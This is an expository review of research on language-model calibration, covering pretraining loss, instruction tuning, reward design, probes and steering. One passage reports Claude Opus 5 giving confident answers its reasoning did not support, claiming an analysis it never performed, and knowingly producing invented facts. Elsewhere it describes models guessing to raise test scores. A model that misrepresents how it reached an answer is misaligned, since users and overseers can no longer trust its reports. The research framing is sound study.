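Base models learn by predicting text, and their training penalty is lowest when their probabilities match the real frequencies. Later training mostly rewards something else, such as a correct final answer or a response that people like. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two calibration plots that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded outputs more probable, but not after it.

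In a multiple-choice test the whole answer is one token, so a model that predicts the next token well tends to be calibrated. Many base models are also calibrated on the meaning of their free-form answers, which is harder to explain because pretraining gives them no signal that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple propose an explanation. Suppose a base model gives its top answer 70% on a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. To keep the sum simple, suppose there are only two possible answers and the training text always contains the right one. If the model gives its top answer a probability of *p*, its average penalty (or loss) is

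*L*(*p*) = −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

If the model assigns 70%, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204, or 0.696. At 60% it is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916, or 0.673, the lowest possible value. At 50% it is 0.693, so exaggerating by ten points gives a slightly higher loss than treating the two answers as equally likely. Training that keeps lowering the loss should therefore remove the exaggeration.

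The same answer can be worded in many ways. To lower its confidence in its top answer from 70% to 60%, the model has to multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3. But it sets probabilities one token at a time, so at the first token it already needs some estimate of how likely each opening is to lead to that answer, and of whether this is a question on which its confidence is 70%.

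The explanation therefore works only if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its answers would be distributed across different meanings, though it doesn't have to identify which answer is right. This prediction is easy when the question asks for the capital of France, but usually not when it requires a long calculation, because the model has to do the calculation to arrive at an answer.

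The argument combines three claims, of which only one has a full proof:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule such as "where confidence is 70%, make it 60%" would lower its loss | Proved, with a version for models that are nearly calibrated |
| Pretraining leaves no improvement of this kind that would be easy to learn | Assumed; a related theorem covers networks with the lowest loss in their class, which real training may not reach |
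| Such rules are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Conjectured; a theorem shows that a small circuit could apply the rule if it had those predictions, but not that training would find it |

The argument also depends on the test questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, but they didn't test this.

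Kalai and colleagues give a simpler argument for a weaker kind of calibration. They take all the texts that a model gives more than a certain probability and imagine scaling those probabilities up or down together. If the total probability of those texts is too high or too low, some scaling would reduce the loss, so a well-trained model should get the total about right. They also prove that a base model calibrated in this sense must make errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. A model could avoid such errors by saying "I don't know" to nearly everything, but it would predict text poorly.

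### Tests on 650 combinations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. They used base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematical sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level problems), and two factual sets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, written reasoning before the answer.

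For each question, confidence was the share of 50 answers, sampled at temperature 1, that agreed with the most common one. Accuracy was the share of questions on which the most common answer was right.

| | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Calibrated | Calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned models | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

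Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but here size made little difference. The same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself didn't prevent calibration.

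To test the condition about predicting answers, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models. For each answer style, the add-on had to give the final answer immediately, matching how often the model gave each answer. On GSM8K, models were well calibrated when the add-on predicted their answers well. Prediction was poor and calibration error was high for answers that followed written reasoning and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This fits the conjecture, but it is a correlation across 15 cases from one model family and one question set.

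The theory also fits the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in image networks. Developers of image classifiers often keep training after the loss on new images has begun to rise, whereas developers of language models usually stop before then.

### What instruction tuning changes

Chat models differ from base models in two ways. Developers have trained them further, and users reach them through a chat format that marks each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, separates the two effects. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and read the token probabilities of the four letters. The table shows the expected calibration error over all four options:

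| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain text | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% even though calibration got worse. The training accounts for about five sixths of the increase in calibration error and the chat format for the rest. For all six models, the base version also had the lowest calibration error when the researchers instead measured confidence with P(True), a stated percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high".

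Some kinds of further training harm calibration more than others. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model. The second had received supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example responses with the same penalty as in pretraining. The third had also received direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other. The version with DPO was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, because DPO doesn't use a proper scoring rule for the text.

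Supervised fine-tuning may still harm calibration somewhat. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests how well models draw at random from a given distribution, measuring the gap between output and target on a scale from 0 to 1. For OLMo 2, an open model with published versions from every stage of training, the gap grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. More training on ordinary text had no such effect. A coding model trained on trillions of extra tokens did about as well as the Qwen2.5 base model it came from. Drawing at random is a different task from answering questions, but the result suggests that each stage of instruction tuning concentrates a model's output on fewer possibilities.

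### Rewards that ignore confidence

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems usually gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose there are two possible answers and, as far as the model can tell, A has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives A with probability *p*, its expected reward is

0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*

The reward is highest when *p* is 1, whereas the pretraining loss was lowest when *p* was 0.6. With enough of this training, the model would answer A every time, so its sampled agreement would be 100% and its accuracy 60%. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) describes the same process in the training updates, which keep adding probability to any answer with even a slight advantage. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the updates that raise accuracy conflict with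 those that would lower calibration error.

For stated confidence, however, a reward that depends only on the answer is the same for "A, 60%" and "A, 99%". It therefore doesn't directly favour exaggeration, but it doesn't correct it either.

The best experimental evidence comes from training the same model with different rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) did this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems. The model was overconfident after training with a reward for correctness alone, but well calibrated after training with rewards based on the Brier score. Other models and question sets showed similar trends, except in one case where many replies had an invalid format. The choice of reward therefore affects calibration, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the overconfidence the correctness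 reward created, because the starting model had already been instruction-tuned.

Xie and colleagues started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose last stage of training had been reinforcement learning. They trained copies of it further, using the same data but a different method for each. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and DPO brought no comparable improvement. This supports the idea that the training objective matters. However, the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the result is little evidence about calibration on unfamiliar questions.

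### A preference for confident answers

When no program can check a response, developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses and use its scores as the reward. If people prefer confident answers, the reward model may learn to score those answers higher, and the chat model may then learn to give them.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor responses that state high confidence. They took two copies of the same response and added a confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the response. When the researchers attached high confidence to the worse of two responses and low confidence to the better one, the reward models scored the worse response higher much more often than they did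 without the confidence scores.

This is good evidence of a bias in reward models, but it doesn't show that human raters have the same bias. The data used to train reward models rarely contains numerical confidence, so the preference for "Confidence: 9" must carry over from something else. One plausible source is an assured tone in the responses people chose, but the experiment didn't test this.

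The effect on finished models is also less clear than the bias. In two pairs of models, stated confidence was more concentrated at the top of the scale after preference training. But when Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B against an ordinary reward model, its calibration error fell on most of their question sets, including from 0.208 to 0.173 on everyday-knowledge questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, which can reduce overconfidence even if confidence goes up a little. For Mistral 7B, calibration error rose slightly on five of the six sets when the model answered without reasoning.

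### No credit for "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than abstaining does. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten widely used tests they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave partial credit.

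"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing because developers try to raise scores on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". In one example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The mathematics is certain, but Kalai and colleagues inferred its link to training from incentives. They didn't compare a model trained with credit for abstaining to one trained without it. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess on every question and still be calibrated if its stated confidence matched its accuracy, such as 10% for guesses that are right 10% of the time. Ordinary grading ignores stated confidence, so a model's score is the same whether that confidence is accurate or exaggerated.

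"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence threshold to the instructions of existing tests. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose 9, and "I don't know" would score zero.

### Answers presented as the model's own

The chat format has an effect of its own because it tells the model who gave an answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed models a question with an answer and asked how confident they were that it was correct. In one version the answer appeared as the assistant's earlier reply, and in the other it was part of the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. On MMLU, the average differences in confidence, in percentage points, were:

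| Method | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Choice of phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 26%", is the largest of these averages. The effect in single models ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B, with confidence stated as a percentage, to 46 points for Qwen3 30B, with confidence stated as a phrase. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, should have had the opposite effect and raised confidence in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer as more believable because the answer appears to be its own, but they didn't test this explanation.

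The remedy is to ask the question in a new prompt, with the model's answer moved into the user's message. This requires no retraining, and it reduced average calibration error by 0.10 with P(True), 0.18 with stated percentages and 0.26 with phrases.

Those reductions may overstate the benefit in ordinary use. The test presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including the three wrong ones. A calibrated model's confidence would average 25% over the four options, so almost anything that lowered these models' high confidence would have improved their scores. The effect was smaller but still clear on an open-ended version of MMLU, which is closer to ordinary use because it lists no options. Calibration error there fell by an average of 0.06 to 0.18, depending on the method.

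Presenting the answer as the user's instead of the model's also doesn't remove all the overconfidence. The confidence figures for four competing options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

### Why reasoning can both harm and help

Written reasoning makes sampled agreement less calibrated, but the reasoning models' stated confidence was more accurate than the chat models' in the LifeEval test. These results are compatible because sampled agreement and stated confidence are different measures.

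Suppose a model works through a problem ten times. It gets 42 in six runs and a different answer in each of the other four. Its sampled agreement is 60%, which is a good estimate of the chance that a single run is right. But the most common answer, 42, is very probably right, because separate mistakes rarely lead to the same number. If this happens on many problems, the most common answer will be right nearly every time and the model will look underconfident by almost 40 points. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern when base models reasoned through GSM8K problems.

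Despite such underconfidence, sampled agreement can still rank answers well, as it did in Welch and colleagues' test of visual mathematics.

A model states its confidence after it finishes reasoning, so the number can reflect what happened along the way, such as a failed check or two methods that gave different results. Written reasoning breaks the condition that the model can predict its answer in advance, which matters for sampled agreement but not for stated confidence. However, Nakkiran and colleagues' theory doesn't imply that stated confidence will be calibrated, and they didn't test whether it is.

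Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, show how much it can matter when confidence is measured. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on mathematics and measured confidence by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. Before the model began to reason, its confidence tended to be higher on problems it would fail than on those it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.32 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.59 for the original model.

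The same kind of confidence was helpful after the reasoning. A vote among all the trained model's answers was right on 57.4% of problems, and a vote among the most confident tenth was right on 62.8%. For the original model, this selection raised accuracy only from 46.2% to 46.4%. These figures use token probabilities and measure how well confidence ranks answers, so they support the point about timing but don't explain why reasoning models state better numbers.

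Reasoning models can also be better calibrated than chat models and still be poorly calibrated. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), models trained with correctness rewards are systematically overconfident and need separate training for calibration. The commercial reasoning models that did well on LifeEval may have had such training, but their developers haven't published enough about their methods to tell.

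## Do models know more about their accuracy than they say, and can the reports be corrected?

A model's internal activity often holds more information about whether its answer is right than its stated confidence does. Cacioli compared the two in Gemma 3 4B, the small model that stated near-maximum confidence for almost every trivia answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a simple classifier given the model's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.805.

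### How a probe works

Researchers call such a classifier a probe. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, save the activations at one layer and one token, and mark each answer as right or wrong. They then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the mark:

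prediction = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and a constant *b* of 0.3, the probe's prediction is 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.8. The model itself doesn't change. The test has to use new questions, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training questions by chance.

Cacioli tried six combinations of layer and token. The weakest, at the first layer, scored 0.619, and the best, at a middle layer, scored 0.837. Part of the gap didn't require a probe, since the spread of the first token's probabilities scored 0.701.

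### Two nearly perpendicular directions

We can picture a probe's weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each activation, where the prediction rises as the activations move along the arrow. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one arrow for accuracy and another for stated confidence in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They measured accuracy on each question as the share of right answers in 50 attempts. For stated confidence, they used a separate prompt, in which they told the model not to solve the problem and asked how likely it was to succeed.

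In Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on test questions and up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' arrows stayed below 0.04 at every layer. A cosine is 1 if two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Random arrows in a space of this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or −0.02, so the two probes were nearly as unrelated as random arrows. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information needed to state its confidence accurately, but that its stated confidence doesn't reflect this information.

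Perpendicular directions can still give related predictions, because different activations may rise and fall together. To check for this, Miao and Ungar found ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence, then removed the confidence directions from the activations. The accuracy probe kept 72–96% of its explanatory power, so there was some overlap, but not much. However, the accuracy directions explained only 17–28% of the variance in accuracy that the confidence directions left unexplained, so the internal information about accuracy was far from complete.

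The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar drew a second pair of arrows by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values. The cosine between these arrows was as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. They attribute the reversal to reasoning that interferes with the confidence report. But the combined prompt asked for the confidence number first, and they took their measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so any interference must come from preparing to solve the problem.

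### Reading accuracy and adjusting the report

Miao and Ungar correct a model's stated confidence in two steps. First, they use the probe to predict the model's accuracy on a question, and they adjust the prediction with a conversion fitted on held-out questions. Second, they steer the model by adding a multiple of a confidence arrow to its activations while it states its confidence. For Llama on mathematics problems, a strength of −0.5 lowered average stated confidence from 45% to 29%, and a strength of +0.5 raised it to 71%. They measured this effect at strengths from −2 to +2 and looked up the strength that would make stated confidence match the predicted accuracy. If the predicted accuracy were 29%, for instance, Llama would need a strength of about −0.5.

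The expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics problems fell for all three models:

| Model | Stated confidence | Several prompts combined | Steered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, though these figures give factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4.

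The second step only makes the model state roughly what the probe predicted, so the gain comes from the probe and its conversion. A program could show users the probe's prediction directly, but Miao and Ungar don't report how well that would work, nor do they report AUROC. The average gap between a question's confidence and its accuracy fell, from 40 points to 9 for Mistral, but lowering every stated confidence would have achieved part of that. The correction probably adds resolution, because the probe's predictions vary with accuracy, but these scores don't show how much.

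A steering vector built from mathematics problems also shifted confidence on trivia, general knowledge and common misconceptions, so the control carries over to other topics. This result doesn't show whether the probe's predictions carry over too, and the full correction was tested only on mathematics. The method also needs questions with checkable answers, access to the model's activations and a second run of the model. Nobody has shown that it works in models much larger than these.

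### When a confidence report takes shape

A model could assess its answer only when a user asks for its confidence, or as it finishes the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examined when Gemma 3 27B does this, mainly on trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer and then a request for its confidence. The line break just after the answer is a useful place to look because the model processes text in order and has not yet reached the request.

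In one experiment, the researchers took the activations at this line break from a question with low stated confidence and inserted them into a run with high stated confidence. The stated confidence dropped, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping activations between two high-confidence questions had no such effect. The swap worked best around layer 26 of 62, while the same swap at the last token before the report worked only at later layers. This suggests that the model forms an assessment at the line break and retrieves it later.

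Kumaran and colleagues then blocked the flow of information between tokens. Preventing the last token before the report from drawing on the question or answer changed about 10% of reports, no more than in a control test. Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%. Since most reports stayed the same, and blocking the line break made no difference with a longer prompt, the information must also travel by other routes. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small, where the written reasoning provided more of these routes.

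Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on token probabilities, so stated confidence reflects more than how probable the answer's words were. However, it was no better than average token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

Kumaran and colleagues asked the model about an answer it had already given, while Miao and Ungar asked for a forecast before any attempt. This difference may explain why confidence followed accuracy to some extent in the first study, with an AUROC of 0.71, while Miao and Ungar found nearly perpendicular arrows. A model may be able to assess a finished answer better than it can predict its own success.

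### Unsure in the reasoning, confident in the answer

Sometimes a model's written reasoning shows doubt that its answer leaves out. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 often gave confident final answers that its written reasoning couldn't support, mostly in mathematics. In one puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube, the model settled on B in its reasoning as the typical answer to such problems. Its reply presented B as the result of analyzing the diagonals on the faces, but the reasoning contained no such analysis.

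Anthropic found the pattern by having an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. Claude models also read about 400 episodes in full, and a person checked the notable claims. Anthropic doesn't say what share of answers had the problem. Training episodes also differ from ordinary use, partly because they can reward a lucky guess. In monitored internal use, less than 0.01% of completions seriously misrepresented how the model had reached its answer.

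This method can only catch doubt that the model writes down. To look for unwritten doubt, Anthropic used a tool that turns the model's activations into short descriptions. In an early version of Opus 5, these descriptions labeled some invented facts as fabrications while the model was producing them. Anthropic mostly applied the tool to episodes that other checks had already flagged, so the results don't show how common this is. The descriptions are also a model's output and can be wrong.

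### What a probe shows about knowledge

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract information about accuracy from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. For example, Kumaran and colleagues could predict both correctness and stated confidence from activations at tokens where steering had no effect on the report.

It also doesn't show that the information is about the model itself. Researchers fit the probe using an answer key, so it may just learn which questions are hard. If a model is good at algebra and bad at geometry, any activations that mark a question as geometry will help predict the model's accuracy. Miao and Ungar's probe works before the model starts to answer, so it can't be detecting mistakes in the answer.

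An outside model can make such predictions too. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to state confidence in GPT-4o's answers. Averaged over five question sets, Llama's figures had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.164 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's activations, so a probe is good evidence of self-knowledge only if it predicts accuracy better than an outside model given the same question and answer.

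Testing a probe on new topics also helps show whether it has learned a general signal of being right or only a marker for one topic, such as geometry. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Its ECE was 0.10 on similar questions but 0.38 on six other question sets, and its AUROC was poor on both (0.55 and 0.53). The probe used only the last layer, so the result doesn't rule out better probes, but it shows that a probe can have a low ECE on one topic even when it has learned very little.

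### Rescaling the numbers

The easiest correction leaves the model unchanged and converts its confidence figures. Developers compare confidence with accuracy on held-out questions and might find, for example, that 90% should become 75%. Guo and colleagues recommended fitting a single temperature for all of a network's scores. Isotonic regression, which Miao and Ungar applied to their probe, instead fits a step function that never decreases as confidence rises.

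Rescaling corrects the numbers but adds no resolution, and a staircase rescaling can slightly reduce resolution by merging neighbouring levels. The correction needed also depends heavily on the topic. Subtracting 25 points everywhere would fix the average overconfidence of Michael and colleagues' models on logic puzzles, but it would leave them underconfident by 37 points on reading comprehension.

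### Changing the prompt

Prompting requires neither training nor held-out questions, but its effect is hard to predict. One method, shown in the middle column of the steering results above, asks for confidence with several prompts, from cautious to confident, and combines the numbers. It reduced the error for Mistral and Qwen but tripled it for Llama.

Li and colleagues tested a simpler version, which asks three times for several candidate answers with confidences and averages the results. They compared it with two kinds of training on questions that combine facts from different articles. The other four question sets covered school mathematics, trivia, yes/no questions with hidden steps, and common misconceptions. Averaging their results for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gives:

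| Method | ECE, training topic | ECE, other sets | AUROC, training topic | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Three prompts averaged | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Training on sampled agreement | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Training with a scoring rule | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Averaging three prompts barely changed the ECE on the other sets, and on school mathematics it worsened it for all three models. Averaging improved resolution on some sets and reduced it on others.

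### Training on repeated answers

Agreement among a model's sampled answers often contains more information about its accuracy than a single stated number, so one approach is to train the model to state that agreement directly. SaySelf, the version in the table, built its training data by sampling 100 answers to each of 90,000 questions. It improved both measures on the training topic, but most of the gain disappeared on other topics.

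Cacioli tried a similar approach on Gemma 3 4B and registered the plan in advance. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence for each question based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. These targets measure how often the answers are right rather than how often they agree, so they require an answer key. Following the plan, he kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers.

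The training failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model could do well in training by outputting 95% every time. Under the registered rules, this result ended the study.

Cacioli then removed the filter, a change he hadn't planned in advance. On new trivia questions, AUROC rose to 0.774. A copy of the model trained with the same targets shuffled across questions scored 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each target to its question. The retrained model gave almost only two confidence figures, 95% and 5%. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated at 95% and 22% of those it rated at 5%. Its resolution had improved, but it was overconfident by 18 points at the top and underconfident by 17 at the bottom, which rescaling could fix on this topic. Accuracy was still down, at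 49.7%. It had fallen just as far when the training data contained only right answers, so the wrong answers are unlikely to be the cause.

Less of the gain carried over when the topic changed. On MMLU's school and university questions, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on those questions rose from 54% to 77%, and trivia training can hardly have added enough knowledge to explain that. Cacioli suggests one possible explanation is that the new answer format brought out what the model already knew.

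### Rewarding the right number

*ConfTuner*, the last method in the table, trains the stated number with a proper scoring rule. It looks at the probability *q*ᵢ that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100 and applies the penalty

Σ *q*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score averaged over the numbers the model might state, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Two thousand answers were enough, with no repeated sampling. The method improved resolution as well as calibration, and both gains carried over to the other question sets. Results differed between models, however. On the training topic, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen.

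Damani and colleagues put the Brier score into reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to reason, answer and state its confidence together. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, then

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

For an answer with probability *p* of being right, stating confidence *p* maximizes the expected reward, at *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². The model therefore gains most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the probability that it is right. Not every proper scoring rule has this effect. With the logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets 0.

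They trained Qwen2.5 7B on the same multi-paragraph questions as their probe and tested it on these and six other sets:

| Training | ECE, training topic | ECE, other sets | AUROC, training topic | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

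Adding the Brier score lowered accuracy on the training topic by less than one point. The gain in resolution carried over almost fully to other topics, while the calibration carried over only partly. But resolution doesn't always carry over. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tested a reward based on the Brier score alone. After training on trivia, a Qwen2.5 7B model had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia but 0.67 on school mathematics, and its ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.33. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer.

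### Reasoning models that rarely state low confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence numbers that a model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, reports that before such training, three recent open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of their answers were wrong. The paper proves that the less likely a model is to produce a number, the weaker the training signal for that number. If a model gives a confidence of 30% once in a hundred replies, even a large advantage for that number has little effect.

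When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't rise. They conclude that the model was mostly moving between a few high confidence figures. In their final tests, however, average AUROC on eight mathematics sets was 0.82 after training, compared with 0.72 for the original model, so the reward did improve resolution. Confidence still responded too little to difficulty. Between an easier and a harder mathematics set, accuracy dropped by 39.1% and average confidence by only 9.7%.

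Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own mark, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which still averages 60%. The training data includes each target equally often, so low targets are as common as high ones. The model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones, which avoids the choice that Cacioli's filter was meant to make.

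| Qwen3 8B | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other topics | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Outside mathematics, fine-tuning alone lowered the confidence scores but made them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Combining fine-tuning with any of the five reinforcement learning methods tested improved both calibration and this separation. On the unfamiliar topics, all five combinations still had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.19.

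## How well do models answer questions whose answer is a probability?

A question whose answer is a probability may require a model to calculate a chance from given numbers, produce outcomes in the right proportions, or estimate the chance of an uncertain event. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so each needs its own test.

| Task | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
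| Calculating | A bag holds 98 blue and 99 red marbles. What is the chance of drawing red? | Compare with 99/197, or 50.3% |
| Drawing | Draw a marble from this bag and name its colour | Repeat many times; about half the answers should be "red" |
| Forecasting | Will this cancer trial run to completion? | Group many forecasts and count the outcomes |

Recent models calculate well when they write out the steps, as they did on Jhang's base-rate and two-group problems.

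### Token probabilities for a bag of marbles

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested whether token probabilities match the probabilities implied by the numbers in a prompt. In one prompt, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the text stops just before naming the colour of the marble he grabs. "Red" should get a probability of about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

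The test has 165,000 marble problems, which combine 110 ordered pairs of colours with many pairs of numbers. Another 33,600 problems are short stories, such as one about lightning striking a tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. In the remaining 4,500 problems, the next token should be a number drawn uniformly from a short interval. The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models, along with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They told the instruction-tuned models to match their output to the numbers.

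They first checked how much probability fell on the listed words at all, adding up variants such as "red" and "Red". They then measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. With 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of another, the correct probabilities are 0.34 and 0.66. A model that puts everything on the more numerous colour is off by 0.34 on each, and its distance is √(0.34² + 0.34²), or 0.48. The average distances for some of the instruction-tuned models and for three simple rules were:

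| | Marbles | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: 70% on the more numerous option | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Rule: a random split, between about 27% and 73% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Rule: 100% on the more numerous option | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.55 | 0.57 |

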